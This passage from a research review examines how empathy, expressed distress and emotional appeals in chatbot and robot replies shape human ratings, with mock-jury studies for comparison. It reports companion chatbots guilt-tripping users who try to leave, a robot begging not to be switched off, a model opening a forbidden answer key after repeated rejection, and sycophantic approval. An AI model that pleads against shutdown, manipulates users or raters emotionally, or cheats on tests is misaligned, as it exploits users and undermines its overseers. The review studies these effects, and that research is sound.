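Another 57 participants in the same study talked to chatbots that varied independently in cognitive empathy (seeming to understand the user's feelings) and affective empathy (seeming to share them), each at a minimal, medium or maximal level. Maximal cognitive empathy raised ratings of trust by 0.50 points and usefulness by 0.87 points over the minimal level. Affective empathy had no detectable effect on either rating, although it made the chatbot seem more human and raised participants' sense of closeness to it by 0.27 points.

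However, the instructions didn't separate the two kinds of empathy well. The instructions for cognitive empathy raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's cognitive empathy by 0.31 points, while those for affective empathy raised the same ratings by 0.46. The cognitive empathy instructions also raised perceived competence by 0.80, so participants may have trusted the chatbot more because its answers seemed more capable, with empathy having little effect.

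### AI-written empathy and the "AI" label

Some researchers compare how empathetic AI and human replies are. Others show everyone the same text and change only the label naming its author.

The best-known comparison, from 2023, is now mainly of historical interest. John Ayers and colleagues asked health professionals to compare ChatGPT's answers to 195 medical questions on Reddit with the answers physicians had posted there. The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer 79% of the time, and rated 45% of its answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 5% of the physicians'. But the chatbot's answers averaged 211 words, while the physicians' averaged 52. Because tone, length and content all differed, it is unclear from this study how much of the preference came from empathy.

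*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) studied empathy more directly. Across four experiments, 556 people read accounts of personal experiences along with replies from an AI system and from people, including trained crisis responders. They rated the AI replies as more compassionate and preferred them, even when they knew which replies came from the AI. The raters were onlookers, as most paid annotators are, and the person in distress might have judged the replies differently. As in the comparison with physicians, the AI and human replies could have differed in more than warmth.

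Some experiments keep the wording of a reply the same and change only whether people are told that a human or an AI wrote it. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues gave 6,282 people, across nine studies, AI-generated replies to their own emotional situations. Participants who thought a person had written the reply found it more empathic and supportive than those who thought an AI had. The gap came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feeling or care, and much less from those that emphasised understanding. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, describes an experiment with 22 adults, who rated their conversations as more emotionally supportive, and disclosed more, when they believed the chatbot was human.

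The two sets of results are compatible. Readers can find AI replies very caring and still rate them somewhat lower when they know an AI wrote them. In the experiments by Ovsyannikova and her co-authors, readers who knew this still rated the AI replies higher.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling advice as written by a person or by an AI. According to Petrova (2026), whose article *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* describes the version published in *Science*, participants generally trusted advice more when told a person had written it, but approval influenced their judgement of the conflict equally under both labels.

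When raters compare two AI responses, they usually know that both come from an AI. Any general distrust of machine empathy should therefore lower both scores equally and cancel out in the Bradley-Terry model. It won't cancel out if one response claims to share the user's feelings and the other only describes them accurately. Rubin and colleagues' results suggest that distrust would lower the score of the response claiming a shared feeling more. The low ratings for personal stories in PRISM are consistent with this.

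### Empathy from customer-service chatbots

Experiments on customer service have often found that chatbots' displays of feeling don't help. In *Bots with Feelings* (2022), Elizabeth Han, Dezhi Yin and Han Zhang studied service chatbots that expressed positive emotion. According to Georgia Tech's *Cheerful Chatbots Don’t Necessarily Improve Customer Service* (2022), these chatbots had less effect on customers' evaluations than anticipated. Customers don't expect a machine to have emotions. Some react badly when one displays them, and a company can't easily predict which customers will.

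The effect may also depend on what the chatbot expresses empathy about. Han, Yin and Zhang (2022), in *Chatbot Empathy in Customer Service*, proposed that empathy for a customer's bad experience makes a chatbot seem warmer and improves evaluations of the service, while empathy about the chatbot's own failure makes it seem less competent and worsens those evaluations. They describe their laboratory evidence as only suggestive. The distinction makes sense, though, because a chatbot that says it understands how annoying its mistake must be also reminds the customer of it.

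Yin and other researchers later ran three experiments, including some with a live language model, and found that empathy could worsen customers' reactions. An employee who says "I share your frustration" can calm a customer, but the same approach can backfire when a chatbot tries it, according to University of South Florida's *USF study reveals chatbots with empathy can worsen customer reactions* (2026). Yin says that empathy from a chatbot can feel intrusive and undermine trust. Forbes BiH's *Prijateljski chatbotovi prave više grešaka i više nerviraju kupce*, which covers the same research, adds that the empathic chatbots annoyed customers more than human employees or less friendly chatbots did. Customers disliked the idea that a non-human system could recognise and respond to their emotions. They also thought the chatbot less competent and were less satisfied with the service.

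This result is nearly the opposite of what Kadambi and colleagues found, since a halo effect would have raised perceived competence. In their experiment, going from minimal to maximal warmth reduced frustration with the chatbot by 0.74 points. Their participants, mostly young adults, were chatting about biology, history, healthy living or relationships, and had no complaint to settle. Someone who wants a refund may see a sentence of sympathy as a delay, or as a substitute for the refund. The kind of warmth also differed. An AI that says "I share your frustration" is claiming a feeling, and the label experiments suggest that readers discount such claims when they come from an AI. An offer to fix the problem right away could also seem warm without claiming any feeling.

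If this explanation is right, a third-party annotator who reads a customer's complaint and an empathic reply may rate the reply higher for a sentence that would have irritated the customer, because the annotator isn't waiting for the refund. A reward model trained on such ratings would then favour empathy in a setting where customers would rather not have it.

### Belief in false health advice

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested whether a chatbot's conversational style makes people more likely to believe misinformation. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant chose one question from a prepared set and received a false answer in either a more or a less conversational style. Participants found the chatbot more credible when it was more conversational, even when it made claims that Liao calls ridiculous, such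 as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy.

McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports the direction of these effects but not their size. He describes the more conversational chatbot as more personable, which is close to warmth but not the same. Sundar points out that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question, and such an answer could be more credible without being any kinder. The experiment is therefore good evidence about conversational style as a whole but weaker evidence about friendliness.

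Liao and Sundar explain the effect with what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines lack human intuition and judgement. People relied on it less when the chatbot was more conversational. But in the customer-service experiments, a chatbot's claim to share the customer's feelings seems to have made people more aware that they were dealing with a machine. Conversational ease may make a chatbot seem more human, while claiming emotions that people don't believe it has may make it seem less so.

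All the answers in the experiment were false, so it can't show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true advice from false or just more willing to believe any advice. Either effect could lead people to prefer a personable wrong answer to a plain correct one. But if the style makes all answers more believable by the same amount, it wouldn't change which of two equally personable answers people prefer.

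Liao and Sundar also tried four designs for checking the answers: no way to check, a small warning icon, an optional button, and a button that users had to click before continuing. The icon had little effect. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those given the optional button clicked it, but they may have been more sceptical to begin with, so their results alone can't prove that checking reduces trust. Still, the results fit the lens model's prediction that people rely less on an answer's manner when they can examine its substance.

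### Enjoyment and benefit

In a 2026 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, Braden Hall and William Hart examined whether AI encourages lax thinking on its own or because people prefer validation. They had 438 people each pick a romantic or relationship problem that mattered to them and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's views, another challenged them, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

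Lee (2026) summarises the results in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees") without giving effect sizes. People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. People liked the default chatbot about as much as the validating one, enjoyed talking to it about as much and put about as much thought into the conversation.

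A developer would therefore choose the validating chatbot if they collected only ratings of enjoyment, but the challenging one if they asked people how much they had learned. The experiment doesn't isolate tone, because the chatbots differed in whether they agreed with the user. It also doesn't show that being challenged benefited people. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart measured how much people felt they had learned and how much they wrote, not whether they made better decisions. Someone whose views are challenged has more to reply to, and a long message may be a sign of defensiveness as much as of reflection. Each participant had only one conversation, and people might like a challenging chatbot more or less after several months.

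Cheng and colleagues came closer to measuring harm by asking participants how right they had been in the conflict and whether they would apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. In the Reddit stories, approval in a plain tone raised people's belief that they were right by 2.07 points out of 7 and lowered their willingness to repair the relationship by 1.34. In the live conversations, the changes were 1.03 and 0.49 points. Approval also made people rate the AI more highly.

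For the Reddit stories, there is some basis for calling this harmful, since the top commenters had judged the posters to be in the wrong. It is harder to say for the live conversations, because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts and the critical chatbot condemned the user whatever had happened. Some of those users had presumably behaved reasonably, so the approving chatbot gave them better advice and their higher ratings for it could have been correct.

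A friendly tone had no detectable effect on these outcomes. In the Reddit stories, people's belief that they were right differed between the friendly and plain tones by 0.15 points when the response was critical and by about 0.08 when it was approving. Any harm came from the approval, whether the tone was friendly or plain. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing the style of a sycophantic response is unlikely to make it less harmful.

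A considerate manner can even make people more receptive to disagreement. Tech and Social Cohesion's *Designed to Agree* describes two experiments in which 1,035 US adults discussed one of their most deeply held political positions, on subjects such as gun regulation or Ukraine, with a chatbot that challenged it. One version of the chatbot was blunt, a second hedged and acknowledged the participant's view, and a third also paraphrased their words and asked questions. After talking to the third version, people held less extreme views, felt less negatively about those who disagreed with them and showed more intellectual humility.

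All three chatbots argued against the participant, so approval can't explain this result, but they differed in more than tone. The gentler versions avoided flatly contradicting the participant, which made the disagreement milder, and a chatbot that asks questions also gets people to examine their own reasons. Not everyone considers a less extreme political view a benefit. The experiments still suggest that a chatbot can be considerate without taking the user's side, and that people may be more willing to reconsider their views when the chatbot is considerate.

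## Responses that express distress or ask for pity

A search of research preprints found no study in which people, reward models or AI judges scored the same response with and without distress. It is therefore an open question whether a response scores higher when the AI system sounds hurt, afraid or needy. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) compares people's preferences among rote, empathic and explanatory apologies from chatbots, but a chatbot can apologise without sounding distressed. The very negative replies that sometimes won on Arena don't answer this question either, because Arena's label covers anger, sarcasm and dismissal rather than pleas for pity.

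The available evidence is indirect. It mostly concerns whether people do what a distressed machine asks, help it, or keep talking to it.

### Robots and chatbots that ask for sympathy

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018), 85 people, nearly all students, spent about ten minutes with a small humanoid robot. The robot joked and talked about itself with some participants and kept to the task with the others. An experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. To about half of them, the robot responded, "No! Please do not switch me off!" and said it was scared it would not "brighten up again".

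Of the 43 people who heard this objection, 13 (30%) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who switched the robot off waited an average of 10.0 seconds if it had objected and 4.7 seconds if it had not.

Sympathy explains only part of the hesitation. Some participants said they felt sorry for the robot or didn't want to act against its will, but others were surprised, curious about what it would do next, or worried about doing something wrong. Participants hesitated longest, 14.4 seconds on average, when a robot that had been impersonal until then objected. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the emotional plea clashed with the impression people had already formed.

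The robot's friendliness had no detectable effect on whether people left it on. Friendliness made the robot more likeable, but likeability didn't explain how long people hesitated. Participants rated likeability after the switch-off decision, so their ratings could have shown whether pleading made the robot more or less likeable. But the paper reports likeability only for the friendly and impersonal styles, not for objecting and silent robots.

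*Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* (Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues, 2007) describes an earlier experiment in which the robot begged to stay on in every condition. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off, even though the researchers had told them that this would permanently erase its memory and personality. The researchers had instructed them to switch it off, whereas Horstmann's participants had a choice. The experiment can't show the effect of begging because it had no silent robot for comparison.

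In one experiment, people took longer to switch off a robot that had given intelligent suggestions in a game, even though they reported liking the game less with that robot (an average of 4.4, against 5.3 with the less intelligent one). They took longest, 34.5 seconds, when the robot was also agreeable, compared with 11.8 seconds when it was neither. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, so these figures are imprecise.

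*Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a situation closer to what a rater might see, in which a chatbot has just made mistakes. In the study, 244 people labelled 20 images with a chatbot that was right about the first 12 and wrong about the last 8. It then apologised, explained its errors and promised to do better. When it expressed more emotion, people offered it more comfort and were more willing to help it, partly because they felt more empathy for it. That doesn't mean they thought better of its work, since people may comfort a chatbot because it has performed badly.

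Language models can respond to distress too. In a test in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had just enough time to finish its own task when a message arrived from another AI agent. The model almost never replied if the message expressed moderate frustration or less, but almost always did if the other agent described itself as stuck or demoralised. A stuck agent also needs a reply more, so the model may have responded to the need rather than the emotion. The model wasn't scoring anything in this test, but the result is still a reason to test AI judges as well as people.

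### Companion apps that plead when users leave

Companion apps offer chatbots as friends, partners or sources of support, and many of their makers earn more when users stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how chatbots on six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatted briefly and then said it was leaving.

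On five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used at least one manipulative tactic. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced none. Only some of the manipulative replies expressed distress. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Replies implying that the user's leaving would hurt the chatbot made up 21% of the manipulative ones, or about 8% of all replies on the five apps.

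The researchers then tested several of these tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received either a neutral farewell or a manipulative one. The needy version of the manipulative farewell was "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" In another experiment, 1,137 people only read a short exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

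| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using the app (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 15.9 | 45.6 |
| Says it needs the user | 0.93 | 41.7 | 70.0 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to say | 3.60 | 97.8 | 43.0 |
| Pretends to grab the user's arm | 1.59 | 63.3 | 73.8 |

The needy reply kept people talking for longer, but it made readers much more inclined to leave the app and raised their intention to criticise it to others from 35 to 62 out of 100. A reply that hinted at more to say kept people talking far longer, with no detectable increase in either intention. Long conversations can therefore result from curiosity as well as emotional pressure.

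Anger helped explain the extra messages after the needy reply, while guilt and enjoyment did not. However, people reported these feelings only after the conversation ended, so the extra messages could have affected their answers. In a sample of conversations where people wrote back, 54% of those who got the needy reply responded politely and 21% pushed back, including one who wrote "I'm leaving now. you're going to stop existing lol".

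The reading experiment is the closest of these to a preference rating, because people judged a response they had no part in. Its results suggest that raters would rate a needy farewell lower. But that reply was an attempt to stop someone from leaving and contained nothing useful, so readers may be more forgiving of a correct answer that includes an expression of fear.

### Distress-like text from language models

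Some language models produce text that resembles distress unprompted. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models various questions, including unsolvable number puzzles, and repeatedly rejected their answers. A Claude model scored the replies for frustration from 0 to 10. In the eight-turn puzzle conversations, Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 5 or more in over 70% of cases, while models outside Google's Gemma and Gemini families did so in less than 1%. Gemini 2.5 Flash apologised in one reply for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle". Newer models may behave differently. These results don't establish whether such text reflects feeling, but its effect on ratings doesn't depend on that.

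If raters rewarded distress, preference training might increase it. Soligo and colleagues compared three model families before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. They gave each model the opening of a reply and had it write the rest. Gemma continued neutral openings with highly frustrated text 2% of the time before post-training and 6% afterwards. Across their tests, post-training reduced frustration in the other two families, Qwen and OLMo.

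The researchers couldn't tell which step of post-training caused the change in Gemma. Preference training is usually one of those steps, but raters may have had little chance to influence the change. When Soligo and colleagues rejected answers to ordinary requests, no model reached a score of 5 until the third turn, so a preference dataset made up mostly of short conversations would contain few distressed replies for raters to reward or penalise.

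Soligo and colleagues also reduced this behaviour using direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. Training on 280 pairs of puzzle conversations in which the calm version was preferred cut Gemma's share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%. The preferences came from the frustration scores, so the experiment can't show which version people would have chosen.

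A developer could also train a model to sound as if it has feelings. *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) describes a reward that scores each answer from 0 to 10 for how strongly it suggests will, feelings or awareness in the speaker. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that most of the commercial models it tried refused its prompts up to 80–100% of the time. It explains the refusals by many commercial models' reluctance to describe themselves in emotional terms, which it attributes partly to RLHF, but it doesn't test this explanation. Even if RLHF is responsible, raters may have been following a developer's rule against such language rather than their own reactions.

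Distress can also fall without anyone rewarding a calmer tone. Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, found that Gemma 3 27B had an average frustration score of 4.6 after four rejections on ordinary requests, compared with 0.3 in matched conversations without rejection. They then trained the model to imitate its own correct maths solutions, with some examples of finding and fixing errors. Calm and neutral solutions both reduced the rise in frustration, with no significant difference between them. A drop in distress after training is therefore weak evidence that raters disliked distress.

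In the same experiments, Gemma broke rules or otherwise misbehaved in 65% of the test scenarios after seven rejections, compared with 49% after seven neutral messages. Most of the increase came from opening a forbidden answer key. Raters who marked down replies from such conversations could be reacting to cheating rather than to distress, which is a reason not to rely on ratings of naturally distressed replies.

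### Helping a machine and rating its answer

Leaving a robot on is a decision about how to treat it, whereas a preference rating is supposed to judge a response. Someone can feel sorry for a chatbot, spend time reassuring it and still think its answer was poor. Attention is even weaker evidence of approval, because people also attend to things that annoy or puzzle them.

If a developer rewarded a model for each further message from the user, the needy farewell would receive a higher reward than the neutral one, and some of that reward would come from angry users' messages. The needy farewell would probably score lower than the neutral one if the developer instead used ratings from readers like those in the experiment on leaving the app.

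When a response asks for a good score, a rater can help the chatbot by giving it one. A rater who gives a high score to "please don't rate this badly" may be doing the chatbot a favour, much as some of Horstmann's participants did for the robot when they left it on. That rater might not do the same for a chatbot that said it was afraid but asked for nothing. A direct test should therefore separate the expression of fear from the request.

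### An experiment that would answer the question

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compares how often people and reward models prefer a counterfactual rewrite to the original response, for attributes such as vagueness and jargon. It does not test distress, but its method would suit that too. Researchers could keep the answer word for word and add a short passage expressing distress after it.

| Version | Passage added to the same answer |
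|---|---|
| Neutral | This answer covers the question as you asked it. |
| Warm | I hope this helps, and do ask if anything is unclear. |
| Fear | I am frightened of what happens to me when I fail. |
| Request | Please give this answer a good rating. |
| Fear and request | I am frightened of what happens to me when I fail. Please give this answer a good rating. |

Comparing the fear version with the neutral one would show the effect of distress without a plea. If fear made a request more persuasive, the version with both would gain more than the sum of their separate effects. The warm version would show whether any gain was specific to distress or came from emotional language in general. The researchers would need several wordings of each passage, matched for length, so that the result didn't depend on one odd sentence.

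Studies of responses that express distress or ask for pity should include both correct and incorrect answers, since pity may matter most when there is a mistake to forgive. Some raters should judge responses to their own prompts and others responses to a stranger's, and all should be able to declare a tie. Asking raters separately about accuracy, likeability and their own discomfort would help explain any change in the overall score.

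If raters had no preference, each version would win about half of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Detecting a true win rate of 60% with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level takes about 190 independent choices, and detecting 55% takes about 780. Researchers would need more if each rater judged several pairs, because one person's choices tend to be similar.

Researchers should then give the same responses to reward models and AI judges. A reward model trained on few responses that express distress would have to extrapolate from other kinds of text, such as apologies or emotional stories. It could then score distress highly even if the people whose choices it was trained on would not.

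## Emotional appeals in mock-jury studies and in rated arguments

Psychologists have long used trials to study emotional appeals. They give people the same case with more or less emotional evidence and compare the verdicts. Some experiments directly test whether a witness's distress makes people believe her. More recently, researchers have varied how emotional written arguments are and tested different strategies for AI systems that argue with people. Nobody in these studies was grading an assistant's answers, so the results are mainly a guide to how large such effects tend to be and whether people can resist them.

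### How a mock-jury experiment works

Researchers start with one case file, usually a summary, transcript or video of a trial. They prepare versions that differ in the emotional material, such as a calm or a tearful witness, and randomly assign each participant to one version. The participants act as jurors, giving a verdict or choosing a sentence in a criminal case, or deciding whether the defendant is liable and how much to award in damages in a civil case. They often also rate their own feelings and the witnesses' credibility. Participants usually decide alone, though some researchers have them deliberate in a group first.

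*Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone*, from CONCEPT Professional Training, summarises Jessica Salerno's 2017 murder-trial experiment. All 193 participants received descriptions of the victim's injuries and saw neutral photographs. Some also saw gruesome photographs in colour, and others saw the same gruesome photographs in black and white. People who saw the colour versions convicted more often than people who saw the black-and-white versions or only the neutral photographs. Comparing the colour and black-and-white groups is close to a counterfactual rewrite, because removing the colour keeps nearly all the information and reduces the shock.

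### Gruesome photographs and verdicts

A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues found that people convict more often after seeing gruesome photographs than after seeing neutral ones, according to *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* (van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden, 2025). The effect is small, but it is larger when the comparison group sees no photographs.

The choice of comparison group can change a study's conclusion. *Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) describes an experiment in which 41.2% of mock jurors convicted after seeing gruesome photographs, 38.2% after seeing neutral ones, and 8.8% after seeing none. Each group had 34 people, so the gruesome and neutral groups differed by one conviction. Almost all of the effect came from seeing photographs, whether gruesome or neutral. Similarly, a study of AI responses could mistake the effect of an extra example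 for the effect of warmth if it compared a warm reply containing the example with a bare reply.

Emotional wording has had less consistent effects than photographs. Bright and Goodman-Delahunty also varied how gruesome the verbal evidence was, but this changed neither the jurors' emotions nor the conviction rate. In an earlier experiment, however, they found that 34.4% of people given gruesome descriptions voted to convict, compared with 13.9% of those not given them, although the evidence against the defendant was the same.

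Phillips, Peebles and Willmott (2025) came closer to testing tone as it might vary in an AI response. They adapted transcripts of a real rape trial into two versions, one with emotional language and one with neutral language, and showed 217 people a re-enactment with actors. The neutral version led to more guilty verdicts, and people generally remembered it better. So emotional language doesn't reliably help the side one would expect, and it may distract people from the facts.

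Van Doorn and colleagues also found nine experiments that tested which emotions explain the effect of gruesome evidence. Disgust accounted for part of the effect in three of the six that measured it, including both of Salerno's, which were the only ones with at least 50 people per condition. Fear mostly did not, and neither did general anger, although anger at the defendant did in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's experiment. Van Doorn and colleagues conclude that disgust is the main emotion behind the effect. That is plausible, but researchers can't randomly assign people to feel disgusted by a photograph, so the people who reported the most disgust may have differed in other ways that made them readier to convict.

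Feelings about one piece of evidence can also affect how people judge the rest. JD Supra, a site for legal professionals, describes a civil case in which some mock jurors saw a photograph of a severed leg and others only heard a description of the injury. Those who saw the photograph felt more disgust, and this led them to agree more with the plaintiff's evidence on matters unrelated to the injury. They also agreed less with the defence's evidence on those matters.

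*Jurymen Seldom Rule Against a Person That They Like* (2025) reports a similar pattern in three civil cases, each with more than 600 participants. Participants with more negative feelings towards the defendant agreed more with the plaintiff's unrelated evidence, and those who agreed more were more likely to find the defendant liable and awarded higher damages. These results are correlational, so the evidence could also have shaped the feelings. But if the feelings came first, participants could have sincerely believed they were following the facts, because their feelings had already changed how they judged the evidence. Similarly, a rater whose feelings about a reply changed how accurate it seemed could sincerely cite accuracy as the reason for choosing it.

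Phalen, Salerno and Nadler found that the influence of gruesome photographs also depended on the victim's race.

### Victim impact statements and punishment

In a victim impact statement, victims or their relatives tell the court what a crime has done to them. The US Supreme Court barred these statements from death-penalty sentencing in *Booth v. Maryland* (1987), where the defendant argued that they provoked emotion in a decision that should depend on reason. The Court reversed itself in *Payne v. Tennessee* (1991), reasoning that because a defendant may present evidence of his own good character, victims should be able to describe their loss.

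Experiments on victim impact statements have produced divided results. Kunst and colleagues reviewed 36 studies in *The impact of victim impact statements on legal decisions* and thought it too early to draw firm conclusions. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* (Skorinko, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) counts the experiments in that review by outcome.

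| Decision | Experiments | Harsher with a statement | No effect found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death penalty | 24 | 7 | 17 |
| Other sentences | 7 | 5 | 2 |

If the statements never had any effect, chance would produce about one significant result in 24 tests at the usual 5% level. Seven were significant, which is too many to attribute to chance unless researchers left many null results unpublished. Some of the 17 that found no effect may have been too small to detect one. Only three of the reviewed experiments concerned guilt, so this literature is almost entirely about punishment.

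In four experiments with 881 participants in total, Skorinko and colleagues instead varied whether the statements described a low or a high impact. In the first experiment, a murder case, the victim's father said in the low-impact version that he was devastated and had trouble keeping up at work. In the high-impact version, he described the effects on his and his wife's work and mental health, and said he would never get over the death. The high-impact statements made people see the defendant as more culpable, and the same happened in a second experiment, about an armed robbery. In the fourth experiment, they also led to more death sentences.

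The high-impact statements describe more harm as well as more emotion. Greater harm arguably deserves a harsher sentence, so the death-penalty result need not be a bias. The result for culpability is harder to defend. Skorinko and colleagues measured culpability with questions about fault, blame and responsibility, and a murderer is no more responsible for the killing because the victim's father coped badly afterwards. The same material can therefore be relevant to one question in a trial and irrelevant to another. Similarly, a kind tone may be relevant to how helpful a response is but not to how accurate it is.

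Other experiments that Skorinko and colleagues review suggest that the type and strength of the emotion matter. Mock jurors who saw anger in a statement chose the death penalty more often than those who saw sadness. In another experiment, severe emotional harm led to harsher sentences than mild emotional harm, but not harsher than no emotional harm. Statements describing mild harm may have made people more lenient by suggesting that the victim was coping.

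### Distressed complainants and credibility

A complainant's distress is the closest courtroom parallel to a distressed response from a chatbot, because the person making the claims is also the one suffering. *A meta-analysis of the emotional victim effect for female adult rape complainants* (Nitschke, McKimmie and Vanman, 2019) combined 20 studies with 3,128 participants in total and found that people judged a complainant more credible when she was visibly distressed than when she was controlled. According to the University of Queensland (2019), distressed complainants also seemed more credible than those who showed other emotions.

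The researchers describe the effect as small to moderate. By the usual convention, a small effect is a difference of 0.2 standard deviations (d = 0.2) and a moderate one is 0.5. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who saw the distressed version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person who saw the controlled version about 56% of the time with a small effect and 64% with a moderate one. These percentages compare two people who each saw one version, so they aren't directly comparable to the win rates of warm replies. Someone who sees both versions side by side might react quite differently.

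A rating that worked this way would be a clear case of tone bias. Nitschke and colleagues point out that emotional demeanour isn't related to a witness's honesty or accuracy, so people are relying on an uninformative cue. Experience doesn't seem to reduce the effect, since they found no detectable difference between prospective jurors and professionals such as police officers and judges. It also didn't matter whether people watched the complainant or only read about her, which makes the finding more relevant to text. Based on the distribution of p-values across the studies, the researchers concluded that selective reporting was unlikely to explain the effect.

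Emotional displays may affect verdicts less than they affect credibility, because verdicts also depend on other evidence. In an experiment with 240 participants, Pals, Levi and colleagues found that a rape victim's crying led to more favourable judgements of the victim's case, and that greater credibility helped explain this (*Mock Juror Perceptions of a Male or Female Adult Rape Victim Crying in the Courtroom*). But in a preregistered experiment with more than 700 participants, a complainant's distress raised the rated likelihood of the defendant's guilt by only d = 0.17 (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.32). A Bayesian analysis of the same data was inconclusive about whether there was an effect.

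In *Are sad children more believable?*, Rowsell and Colloff (2021) describe two explanations for the effect of distress on credibility. One is that people expect a victim to be upset and become suspicious when she isn't. The other is that her distress arouses compassion, which leads people to believe her. Hackett, Day and Mohr (2008), in *Expectancy Violation and Perceptions of Rape Victim Credibility*, found some support for the first explanation. Emotional expression made no difference to credibility overall, but it did among people with strong expectations about how a victim would behave. Research that Skorinko and colleagues cite is also consistent with a role for expectations, since people find a victim who gives an emotional statement less credible when the crime was less severe.

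Compassion is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos*, a meta-analysis of research on how observers judge innocent victims, found that suffering with a stronger emotional impact can make observers think worse of the victim. One long-standing account is that people want to believe the world is fair, and blaming the victim helps them keep believing it.

### Instructions and deliberation

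Under Rule 403 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its probative value, meaning how much it helps to prove a disputed fact. For a gruesome photograph, the judge has to weigh what jurors would learn about the injuries against the risk that they would convict out of disgust or anger.

A judge deciding whether to admit emotional evidence has to guess how jurors will react to it. In ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017), Salerno says it is complicated to determine when emotion is informative and when it is biasing. Bandes and Salerno (2015) discuss photographs as both information and a means of manipulation. When a judge admits the evidence, or jurors hear something they shouldn't have, the usual remedy is to tell them not to let it influence them improperly.

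Such instructions don't work very well. In a 2006 meta-analysis of 48 studies, Nancy Steblay and colleagues found that inadmissible evidence affected verdicts even when the judge told jurors to ignore it, although jurors seemed to comply better when the judge gave a reason. The analysis covered all kinds of inadmissible evidence, emotional or not. In the preregistered experiment on complainant distress, participants also received one of two types of instruction. The type of instruction didn't detectably change their ratings of guilt or the effect of distress on those ratings.

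In *Judgmental Biases Produced by Instructions to Disregard* (1997), Kari Edwards and Tamara Bryan found that mock jurors judged a defendant more harshly when told to disregard emotional information about him than when they were free to use it. One explanation is that people have to keep a thought in mind to check that they aren't using it. Another is that jurors resent being told what they may consider.

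People's own reports are a poor check on whether they have complied. Van Doorn and colleagues describe an experiment in which school teachers judged a murder case with gruesome or neutral photographs, and 86% said they hadn't relied on emotion. They may well have been right, because the gruesome photographs had no detectable effect on verdicts. But the participants in the civil cases also thought they were impartial, and their feelings predicted how they interpreted the evidence.

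Deliberation might help, since a juror can't easily argue for a conviction by saying that a photograph made them feel sick. Van Doorn and colleagues consider the question open. Discussion could encourage jurors to reason more carefully, or they could cling to their initial view.

There is also a statistical reason why deliberation could either magnify or reduce the effect of emotional evidence. In their study of American juries, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel found that the side with a majority on the first ballot usually wins. If that side always won, and 12 jurors formed their first views independently, the effect of deliberation would depend on how close the case was. In a close case, emotional evidence might raise each juror's chance of favouring conviction from 50% to 60%. The chance of a first-ballot majority for conviction would then rise from 39% to 67%, so the group would magnify a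 10-point bias to 28 points. If the evidence instead raised each juror's chance from 13.9% to 34.4%, as in Bright and Goodman-Delahunty's earlier experiment, the chance of such a majority would rise from almost zero to about 8%, so the group would shrink a 20-point bias to about 8 points. On these assumptions, deliberation protects a defendant least in close cases, where emotion probably influences individual jurors most.

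### Arguments rewritten to be more or less emotional

Most of the evidence about photographs has no equivalent in a chatbot's reply. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, studied short written arguments instead. They collected 250 pairs from British and German parliamentary debates, an online debate portal and a German collection of arguments on health, law, finance and politics. Both arguments in a pair took the same side of an issue, but only one was likely to stir the reader's emotions.

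GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the neutral one to be more emotional, with instructions to keep the meaning. Five people judged each version of the pair: the original, one with only the emotional argument rewritten, one with only the neutral argument rewritten, and one with both rewritten. They said which argument was more convincing and which stirred stronger emotions in them, and they could call it a tie.

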